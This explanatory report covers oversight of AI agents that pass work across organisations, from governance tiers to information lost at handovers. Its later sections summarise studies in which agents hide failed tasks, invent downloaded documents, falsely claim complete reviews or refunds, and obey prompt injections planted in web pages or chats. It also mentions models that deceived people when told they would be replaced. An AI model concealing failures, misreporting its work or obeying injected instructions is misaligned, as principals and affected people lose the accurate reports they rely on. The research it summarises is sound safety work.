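# Overseeing work delegated to AI agents that other organisations run

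## Who gives the work, who runs the agent, and what lies between them

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a database, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers' questions. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which may run on another organisation's systems. Whoever first gave the task then depends on others' reports about the work. For them, overseeing the work means finding out what the agents did and being able to step in when something goes wrong.

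In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from simpler uses of a language model by their loop of planning, acting and observing. They divide an agent into three parts: a model, which does the planning; a "harness", which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back; and a "scaffold", which adds particular tools or a memory. One company may train the model, another may write the harness, and a third may run the finished agent, so there can be more than one answer to the question of whose agent it is.

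### Principals, operators and the delegation chain

The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent does the work. In Reid and colleagues' glossary, the agent acts on the principal's authority, and its actions ultimately count as the principal's. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and controls its systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this party the deployer and distinguishes it from the developer, who builds the model or the software around it. The paper gives the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's systems into its own products but did not develop GPT-4. A company that runs its own agent for its own purposes is both principal and operator.

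Delegation is when a principal or an agent gives an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. A handover is the point where a task passes from one party to the next, and a delegation chain is the whole sequence of delegations from the first principal to the last agent that acts.

Suppose a storm damages the roof of a house and the owner sends the insurer a claim with photographs. The insurer delegates such claims to its own agent. That agent passes the damage assessment to an agent run by an outside firm of assessors, which sends the photographs to the agent of a subcontractor that specialises in image analysis. The subcontractor's agent sends back a description of the damage. The assessors' agent turns this into an estimate of repair costs, which the insurer's agent uses to recommend a payment.

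This chain has three handovers. The insurer gives the work to its own agent, which passes it to the assessor's agent, which passes it to the subcontractor's agent. The insurer is the first principal. The homeowner's payment depends on the result, but the homeowner didn't assign the work to any of these agents and may not know that the subcontractor exists.

The chain may also be longer than the insurer thinks, because the subcontractor's agent could start a copy of itself for every photograph. Chan and colleagues warned that each such sub-agent may malfunction, be compromised by an attack or act against the user's intentions. They also said that in 2024 there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

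An organisational boundary is the line beyond which a party can no longer inspect, command or reverse things by itself. The insurer can read its own agent's records, change its instructions and shut it down, but it has to ask the assessor to do any of this to the assessor's agent. It can reach the subcontractor's agent only if the assessor then asks the subcontractor. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, so a boundary can also fall within one company, between two divisions or even two teams.

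### Common arrangements

In the insurer's chain, agents of different firms deal with each other. Three other arrangements each divide the roles differently.

When an organisation buys an agent as a service, the customer is the principal and the supplier is the operator, or shares that role with the customer. Reid and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence among the ways organisations now obtain agents without technical expertise of their own. They treat customer and vendor as jointly deploying a single agent, because the customer has authority over the system even where the vendor implements some of the controls. This is a sensible way to sort deployments by who may set the rules, but it does not show who can inspect the system. If the insurer rented its claims agent, it could decide what the agent was allowed to do and still be unable to inspect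 the supplier's servers.

An agent can also work inside a customer's systems. Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, for example, responds to incidents across an organisation's computing infrastructure, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read a company's codebase, edit its files and run commands. The model may still run elsewhere, but the agent acts on systems that the customer owns. If the assessor's agent logged in to the insurer's claims database instead of receiving the file, the insurer could record what the agent opened and close its account, but would still not see how the agent reached its estimate.

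In the last arrangement, which concerns testing, the developer of a model may hire an outside contractor to examine what the model can do. The contractor runs the model as an agent in its own test environment. The developer is the principal and the contractor is an operator. This partly reverses the usual difference in knowledge, because the developer depends on the contractor's reports but also built the model. The developer may still lack knowledge of the test environment, including which outside systems the agent can reach from there.

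Two common technical standards support many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data in other systems, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent give a task to another agent, follow its progress and receive the result. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later. Google and its partners launched A2A in April 2025, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it.

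What a delegating party gets back depends on the protocol. An MCP call names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a search term. A2A is built around a "task", which has a lifecycle. In Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a task can finish at once, or the agents can exchange messages about its status over a longer period, and the output is an "artifact". The insurer's agent would open a task for the damage assessment, receive word that the work was under way and eventually get the estimate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the participating agents as "potentially opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internals. This helps firms work together without opening their systems, but it also means that the insurer may see nothing of the assessor's side even when the link works perfectly.

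### Three tiers of governance

A shared protocol does not determine who can set rules for the agents that use it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent comes from | That organisation, across the whole system |
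| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared set of rules and use shared infrastructure | The shared framework vouches for its members | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement, or the platform that sets it, for what passes between them |
| Open environments | No central authority; at most, standards that some participants adopt voluntarily | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents; for everything else, collective action |

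Under singular governance, an insurer that found its agents misreading each other's messages could impose a standard form on all of them. Under federated governance, it would need the other members' agreement. It could agree with the assessor in advance on what a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" means and on how to settle disputes, but it could not rewrite the assessor's agent. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a shared framework.

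In a federated arrangement, the participants may agree the rules among themselves, or a single marketplace may set them. The participants' interests may coincide, as when banks pool what they know about fraud, or conflict, as when sellers' pricing agents compete. The insurer's and the assessor's interests partly coincide. Both want the claim settled, but the assessor may prefer a quick job and the insurer a careful one.

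Open environments have no framework to fall back on. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation there to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it first appears. The organisation can confine its agent to a narrow task with few available actions, or it can let a more general agent rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, much of which Reid and colleagues call immature. Some problems are beyond any single operator's control, such as a failure that spreads through registries and marketplaces that many agents share.

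The lowest tier in a chain may be lower than the first principal expected. A contract between the insurer and the assessor can put their agents under federated governance, but the subcontractor's agent comes under the same rules only if the assessor passes them on. If the assessor's agent picked an image-analysis service from a public directory while the job was running, that link would belong to the open tier, and the insurer would have an unknown party in its chain.

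This complicates Reid and colleagues' claim that an organisation enters a tier through its deployment decisions. Two cases in their report fit the claim poorly. A company may build a service for human customers and classify it under singular governance, and then a customer sends an agent. An agent may also leave its intended setting while it runs. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this by planting instructions that made an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, create a new chat connection and respond to an attacker's bot over Telegram. In both cases the deploying organisation can end up in a riskier tier without having chosen it. Reassessing the tier of each link repeatedly is therefore more useful than classifying a system once.

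### How common such work was in mid-2026

Chains like the insurer's were still unusual in mid-2026, according to evidence that Reid and colleagues gathered from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and start-ups that sell agents. Organisations mainly used agents in two ways. Internally, they used them for work that a person could review or a program could check, such as code and research. Externally, they used tightly limited agents for high-volume jobs such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering routine queries.

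Deliberate coordination between agents was rare even within a single organisation, except in coding, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. No organisation had yet been observed deliberately connecting agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When an externally facing system combined several agents, one typically passed the query and its entire original context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. This arrangement leaves little room for misunderstanding and is much simpler than a chain of three firms.

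Several live systems have an agent on one side and mostly people on the other. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human negotiators. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for operators including DHL, with carriers that still mostly use human negotiators. Reid and colleagues see an agent on the supplier's side as a near-term extension of a system that already works. Payments have gone further. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and banks can each recognise that an agent made it.

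These findings deserve moderate weight. They come from conversations with a selection of firms, and the report thanks only ten people for consultation on industry practice, gives no percentages, and describes its account as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The findings are good evidence of what experienced practitioners were building, but weak evidence of how common this was among organisations.

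Figures for the protocols are larger. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page lists 2,996 organisations that have contributed to the project. Both numbers suggest rapid growth in the connections between agents and tools. But a download may be for an agent that only reads its own company's calendar, so neither number measures how much work crosses an organisational boundary or passes from one firm's agent to another's.

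### Where the idea of visibility came from

Concern about what outsiders can learn about an agent's work predates both protocols. In a paper presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2024, Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They drew on existing ways of overseeing people who act for others, such as employers' reviews of their staff and shareholders' use of audits and company reports to monitor managers. They argued that testing an agent before release could not replace this information, because users and deployers later connect the agent to new tools and give it new instructions.

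"Visibility into AI Agents" examines three kinds of measure. An agent identifier shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to another company's service, and it could include details such as who the agent's user and deployer are. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity so that a deployer or tool provider can flag or block problematic behaviour as it happens. Nobody has to store the activity, which appeals to customers with confidential data, but monitoring catches only what a monitor can recognise immediately. Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can later trace a harm to its source.

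Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. They noted that if agents take over many of a person's activities, records about the agents become records about the person, which governments or deployers could abuse. More detailed collection should therefore depend on how risky the activity is.

Their analysis focused on agents that a deployer runs as a service for users. The deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of such an agent, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach it. In the insurer's chain, three organisations each have a deployer's view of one agent, and the insurer has that view only of its own agent.

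## How knowledge and control shrink with each handover

The insurer can inspect only its own agent, so it relies on the assessor and the subcontractor for information about the other two agents. Economists have studied this situation for half a century as the principal-agent problem, mostly with managers, employees and contractors as the agents. Much of their analysis also applies to software, but one of their best-known remedies does not.

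### Hidden information, hidden action and the cost of checking

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the costs of a principal-agent relationship in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) summarises them. Where the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, the principal pays to monitor the agent. The agent pays for "bonding", meaning whatever it does to guarantee its own good conduct, such as submitting to an outside audit. Even then, the agent makes some decisions that the principal would have made differently, and the cost of these is called the "residual loss".

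A principal can lack information about an agent before the work starts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a used car, whose seller knows its faults when the buyer does not. Buyers come to expect bad cars and offer less, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection. Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises once the work has started, when the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did to produce it. Bengt Holmström analysed this case in 1979.

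Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. A good result is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good result from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from effort and shirks, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good result makes hard work worthwhile for the miner even though the owner still can't see it, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

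Without such a bonus, the owner would have to pay for monitoring. Darapaneni and colleagues model an organisation that lets its agent take a share a of its actions without human review. Reviewing an action costs r. An unreviewed action causes expected harm h, and the harm grows as errors feed into further unreviewed actions, at a rate b. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

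and it is lowest at a = (r − h)/(2bh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With b = 1.5 and harm at three-tenths of the cost of a review, the agent should take about 78% of its actions unreviewed. At eight-tenths the share falls to 8%, and once the harm equals the cost of a review, a person should review everything. Nobody has measured h or b in a real deployment, as the book acknowledges. The model does explain why the right amount of monitoring depends on how far errors spread as well as on how much each one costs. It also assumes that the principal can buy a review if it is willing to pay, which the insurer can be sure of only for its own agent.

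### Which premises carry over to software

Rauba and colleagues argue that a system in which one agent supervises others is a principal-agent problem if it combines unequal information with conflicting goals. Their case for unequal information is strong. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so what a subordinate agent has read reaches the supervisor only if the subordinate passes it on. Even a supervisor who can read the numbers inside a model cannot easily predict the agent's behaviour from them. When an agent explains a decision afterwards, the explanation may differ from the reasoning behind the decision, and the supervisor usually does not see that reasoning. These problems arise even within a single company. An assessor that rents its model from a developer may also be unable to answer the insurer's questions about the model, even if it wants to.

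Conflicting goals are harder to establish. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or worked against their instructions, including simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. These experiments show that a conflict can arise, but the researchers staged the threat, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent that estimates the price of roof tiles would behave.

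Darapaneni and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and still find a residual loss. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. An agent also acts on information that its principal never saw and might have rejected. In their invented example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and, although it gains nothing, places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

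The gold-mine remedy fails here because software has no wage to raise or career to protect. Reid and colleagues add that dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent either. That leaves monitoring and a form of bonding in which developers build limits into the agent, such as a spending cap.

The firms that run the agents, however, respond to money. The assessor chooses the model and decides whether a person checks the estimates. It may pick the cheaper option each time without telling the insurer, which creates the traditional problems of hidden information and hidden action. Paying the assessor more for accurate estimates could change its choices, even though its agent doesn't respond to payment. Anyone who analyses only the software, or treats the agent as an ordinary employee, would miss this.

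### What agents leave out without deceiving anyone

In a November 2026 experiment, Chu and Shen found that unequal information can do harm even when agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims. This contradicts another claim by Rauba and colleagues, that unequal information is harmless under those conditions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) starts from a simple case in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can truthfully report a 50% probability that the order is correct. Combining the two reports still gives 50%, but if the agents told each other the connector types, they would know whether the order was correct.

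Chu and Shen call what disappears here the reporting loss. It is the difference between two prediction errors:

reporting loss = R(P) − R(U)

R(P) is the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the agents' probabilities, and R(U) is the lowest error achievable from all the underlying evidence. Both are measured by logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability a forecast gave to what happened. In the connector case the agents' reports are accurate but contain nothing useful, so R(P) equals log 2, the error of a coin toss, even though R(U) is zero.

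Chu and Shen's main test of this used slightly more detailed orders. One agent held a customer's requirements and the other a product's specifications, such as connector type, capacity and temperature, plus irrelevant details. They ran it with two Qwen models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a small Gemma model. When the agents sent only their probabilities and a formula combined them, 44 of 60 answers were correct with each of the three models. When a fixed rule passed the specifications themselves to a final model, all 60 were correct. Both Qwen models had calculated their probabilities exactly, so their wrong answers came from the limits of reporting only probabilities.

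A probability is sometimes enough. In another task, three agents each read a sensor that was right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the combined probabilities preserved everything relevant. In the insurer's chain, whether a probability is enough would depend on whether each piece of evidence has meaning by itself. The photographs may show that the roof damage is about two years old, but only the insurer knows when the policy began. If the assessor's agent reports only "probably covered", it leaves out the age of the damage, which the insurer needs.

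It helps if the sender knows what the receiver needs. In a third task, one agent held a table of service decisions and the other knew which error code mattered. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (word fragments). When the first agent sent table entries without knowing which code mattered, 74 of 100 answers were correct with either Qwen model. When the second agent first asked for the entry it needed, all 100 were correct. Sending the whole table in a compressed code worked for small tables, but with 1,024 entries the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

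These tasks are small and artificial, and the proportions would not transfer to insurance claims. But no improvement in the models could fix the connector reports, because the information is missing from them.

An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which one model plans and another retrieves. In one case the retrieving model could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. It didn't report the failure, and the planning model kept sending requests that met the same obstacle. The next section covers false claims of success.

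A handover can mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent identified a condition that ruled out an action, such as sending a document outside the company before security staff had approved it. Another step produced the handover, and a final agent chose what to do without seeing the full policy. When the handover stated the condition directly, the final agent never took the forbidden action. When it left the missing approval for the next agent to deal with, 76.7% of handovers no longer presented the condition as binding, and the final agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. In one illustration, the handover mentioned the approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

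Sun and colleagues then tried two repairs on a set of damaged handovers. Restoring the full condition (the order to stop, the missing approval, who could give it and a safe alternative) cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the final agent to check its authorisation cut the rate to 1.6% but left the handover damaged for anyone who used it later. An insurer that looked only at the final action would see little difference between the two repairs.

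The high rates partly result from the experiment's design. The researchers chose in advance how the handovers would reword the conditions, and they instructed the final agent not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle. The experiment is good evidence of how a condition can weaken through handovers, but it gives little indication of how often this happens at work.

### The arithmetic of a longer chain

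Each further handover is another opportunity for such losses. Darapaneni and colleagues express this in a formula. If a handover loses a share e of the principal's intent, 1 − e remains. After two handovers (1 − e)² remains, and after k handovers the total loss is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 0.03, the insurer's chain of three handovers loses 8.7%, a chain of five about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The economist Oliver Williamson used a similar multiplication in 1967 to model how the loss of control between layers of management limits the size of a firm.

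The percentages illustrate a mechanism but are not measurements. Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and chose the 3% themselves, and a "share of intent" has no agreed unit. The formula also assumes that every handover loses the same share, that a loss at one handover does not affect the next, and that nobody restores what was lost.

The last assumption is the easiest to relax. Suppose that a check at each handover catches and repairs a share c of what that handover lost. Then e becomes e(1 − c), and the total loss becomes 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^k. For e = 0.03 this gives:

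| Handovers | No check | Check repairs half (c = 0.5) | Check repairs four-fifths (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

A check that repairs half the losses lets a chain of ten handovers do about as well as an unchecked chain of five. Repairing even half may be difficult, because someone who has only the latest message can spot a gap or a contradiction in it, but not a plausible wrong figure. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want at least one agent in the chain to verify the work against an independent source. The insurer could compare the repair estimate with the homeowner's original photographs, which it already holds. Comparing the estimate with the subcontractor's description would only confirm that the assessor's agent had read the description correctly.

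### Experiments that lengthen the chain

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed short briefs through six handovers and counted how many facts survived. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as the owner of a task, a budget or a deadline. Every agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the whole brief. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five message formats. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved between 61% and 82%. Giving the strong model some analysis to do at each handover made its messages 24% to 53% longer but barely changed their accuracy.

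When the small model had to put the brief into JSON, a format with fixed fields, it lost 20% of the facts at the first handover and only another 4.7 percentage points over the next five. With e = 0.20 at every handover, the formula predicts that 26% of the facts survive all six, but about 75% did. When the small model wrote prose, under an instruction to keep every detail, it lost 3.8% at the first handover, and the formula's prediction of 79% after six was close to the actual 82%. The formula can therefore be nearly right or badly wrong depending on how the agents write their messages, and measuring only the first handover doesn't show how accurate it will be.

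Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handover. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and Zeng detected no damage to the other facts. The agents could not have detected the error from the message, so they copied the wrong name about as faithfully as the correct one, which means that c in the formula was close to zero.

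The results are worse when agents transform the material instead of copying it. Zeng cites work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that repeated translation distorted a text, though less so with tighter instructions and less randomness in the model's output. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated relays of 20 document edits and found more damage in longer relays and larger documents. The insurer's chain resembles these studies more than Zeng's, because each agent has to leave out most of its material as it turns photographs into a description, the description into an estimate, or the estimate into a recommended payment.

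Early mistakes may also matter more than late ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan predicted failure better than anything else, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. This conflicts with the formula's assumption that losses are equal and independent.

None of these experiments varied the organisational distance between agents. In Zeng's chains, every agent ran the same model under instructions from the same researcher. A test of distance would hold the task and the number of handovers constant, and vary whether the agents shared an operator, a log and a vocabulary.

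### What an organisational boundary adds

Without such a test, the case for larger losses between organisations rests on how their systems work. Each organisation keeps its own logs, identity system and monitoring, and Reid and colleagues point out that these do not combine by default. If the repair estimate is too low, the insurer's log shows only a request and a reply, so the insurer can't tell whether the subcontractor's agent overlooked a hole in the roof or the assessor's agent dropped it from the estimate. This opacity makes the agents' mistakes harder to find and repair, which lowers c in the formula, but it does not necessarily make the agents less accurate.

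Words can also change meaning when a request passes from one organisation to another, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. In one of their examples, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney in a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Within one company, a form with required fields prevents many misunderstandings like this. With such a form, the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank and asked for it.

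When work passes between companies, each side may read the same entry differently, and this can happen in any field. For the insurer, "deadline" could mean the day it needs the estimate, and for the assessor, the day the inspection must begin. "Authorised" could mean that the insurer has approved an assessment or that it has approved the repair itself. Both agents would accept the message, both logs would look correct, and a check for missing information would find nothing wrong. Even if the organisations have agreed on definitions, the problem returns whenever one that was not part of the agreement joins the chain.

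An organisation also can't reverse some actions across a boundary on its own. The insurer can restore a file in its own database, but once its agent has accepted another firm's binding quote or sent that firm photographs of someone's bedroom, the insurer needs the firm's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court. These all work at human speed, and the agents may keep acting on the mistake in the meantime. A check made after the commitment can establish what went wrong without repairing it, so the formula's c applies only to checks that come early enough.

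Darapaneni and colleagues recommend limiting damage by letting each agent pass on no more authority than it received. If the assessor's agent may spend up to $500 on the claim, the subcontractor's agent could not spend more than that. The limit holds even where the insurer cannot see the subcontractor's agent, as long as each firm's systems enforce it. It does not prevent errors that cost no money at the time, such as a description that omits the hole in the roof.

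Darapaneni and colleagues observe that when an agent acts across organisations, parties who never signed the delegation can bear its costs. If the omission leads to a low payment, the homeowner pays for the rest of the repair and is the least able of everyone affected to find out which agent made the mistake.

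## How accurate agents' reports of finished work are

The experiments on handovers showed that information can disappear even when every agent reports truthfully. Agents also report work they did not do. The assessor's agent might fail to open the homeowner's photographs, guess the damage from the written claim and send the insurer an estimate "based on the photographs supplied". This message would look the same to the insurer as one from an agent that had studied every photograph.

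### When the task is impossible

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave this behaviour a formal definition. A user sets a goal g. The agent's work leaves a full history of actions and observations, τ, and ends with a final report, R. An evaluation function Φ takes the goal together with either the history or the report, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. "Agentic upward deception" occurs when

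Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Because Φ has only two values, the inequality holds only when a judge who read the report would conclude that the agent had succeeded and a judge who read the history would conclude that it had failed. The user sees only the report. The name comes from management research on subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors.

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks of five types, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and put an obstacle in each:

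- The agent must answer a question from a file, but its tools for reading files are broken.
- The file opens but does not contain the answer.
- The agent cannot read the requested file, and a readable file with a similar name sits in the same folder.
- The agent must download a document and then use it, but has no download tool.
- The agent must download and use a document that does not exist.

Nothing in the instructions encouraged the agent to lie. An agent that guessed still counted as honest if it disclosed that it was guessing.

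The researchers tested 11 models widely used in 2025, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced most of them. On average, the agents hid the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. They hid it in 76.4% of the tasks with an irrelevant file. In 53.6% of the tasks with a similar file nearby, they answered from that file without mentioning the switch. They concealed the failed download in 72% of the tasks without a download tool and 61% of those with a nonexistent document. They wrote a document themselves, sometimes a medical record, and passed it off as the download in 22% of the first set of tasks and 45% of the second.

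Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models with high rates. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. When they dropped this requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Removing the second job from the download tasks lowered the share by 2.5 to 20 percentage points, but the agents invented documents as often as before or slightly more often. Removing hints about the document's content made little difference.

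The researchers also told the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report any anomaly promptly. Hidden failures fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30% for the same three models. Guo and colleagues call these reductions limited, which is harsh for drops of 33 to 48 percentage points. But at these rates, an insurer that gave its assessor's agent this instruction could still expect not to be told about a quarter to a half of the failures.

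### When the task is possible

Most work that people delegate is possible, so these rates don't show how agents report on ordinary jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long but feasible work. Their test, OverclaimBench, has a coding agent review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws or to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. Every tool works, and each set of files is small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers ask the agent to describe how it scoped the review, then compare that description with the record of its tool calls. They count a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file.

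Twelve models from 2026 produced 1,140 reviews, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed that the agent had read everything, 27.5% did not mention the gap and only 19.6% admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Misleading reviews made up from 59% (Claude Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of a model's incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 misled mostly by omission, leaving a gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs and explicitly claiming a complete review in only 8.

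Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete. The researchers made the reviews demanding on purpose, because agents did not reliably overclaim about simpler sets of files, so the rates would probably be lower for easier work.

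Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled flight changes, returns and phone problems. A program had checked whether each conversation left the database in the right state. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases (36%) they claimed success in their closing message. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

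Advani sorted the closing messages by word patterns, and the results agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Advani also examined personal-app tasks in which the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes, so the test did not depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (76%) had recorded success. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out agent designs that always recorded success.

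In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents to a customer's written requirements. The researchers checked the builders' final reports against the record of the work, the delivered software and the feedback the builders had received. This evidence contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and in 3 of 19 reports on attempts to raise an existing agent's score. It contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

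The agents that the builders delivered reported their results less reliably. In 13 of 33 deliveries that extended existing products, an agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One extension of OpenWiki, a documentation tool, left four of its five required output categories empty in every test and still declared its run complete. In a test of another product, an agent that GPT-5.6 Sol had extended achieved none of the five required outcomes but honestly reported that it was blocked.

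There is less evidence on false reports by personal assistants. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on errands in a simulated world of businesses and people. They counted an errand as done only if the businesses' records and the mailboxes confirmed it. The assistant Fo completed 71% of the errands, three foundation models with basic instructions completed 50% to 64%, and the open-source assistant OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands given to both it and Fo. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, and OpenClaw had fewer tools.

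The study treats a claim without a source as a breach of the user's trust. Its overall trust rate was 94% for Fo and 59% to 75% for the three foundation models. That rate also covers unapproved emails, leaked private details and unauthorised commitments, so it does not measure honest reporting alone. In the transcripts, when shipping costs pushed a purchase over budget, the basic assistant paid and then told the user, accurately but too late for them to refuse.

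### Why the rates are so far apart

The studies compare reports with different kinds of evidence and calculate their rates from different groups of cases.

| Study | Evidence against which researchers checked the report | Hidden failures or false claims | Cases from which the rate comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The obstacle they had put in the task | 54% to 76%, depending on the type of task | All tasks of that type, none of which the agent could complete as asked |
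| Smyth and colleagues | The agent's own record of tool calls | 80% | Reviews with at least one unopened file |
| Advani, customer service | The final state of the database | 36% | Failed tasks |
| Advani, personal apps | The final state of the database | 76% | Failed tasks with a recorded verdict |
| Wang and colleagues, builders | The record, the software and the feedback | 14% and 16% | Final reports on new agents and on score improvements |
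| Wang and colleagues, delivered agents | The agent's own logs and stored data | 39% | Deliveries that extended existing products |

Advani's 36% and Smyth and colleagues' 80% are shares of failed runs. As a share of all runs, Advani's figure is about 6%, because the customer-service agents usually succeeded, while Smyth and colleagues' is still about 55%, because most of the reviews were incomplete. An operator could truthfully advertise the share of all runs while a critic quoted the share of failed runs.

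The evidence a report is checked against matters as much. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaiming" for a final response that contradicts evidence the agent already had, whether the work itself is good or bad. Advani uses "false success" for a claim that contradicts the state of the outside world, whether or not the agent could have known. If an agent calls a refund tool, receives a confirmation and passes it on, but the refund never reached the database, its report is a false success but not an overclaim. An agent that finds every defect in a program but falsely claims to have read all the files has overclaimed, even though its review was good enough.

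This difference helps to explain the low rates for the builders in AgentSWE. Eleven builders of new agents finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples they could see, but the agents they built averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. A builder that reported its high score accurately would not have overclaimed, but a customer who relied on the report would have received an agent that hardly worked.

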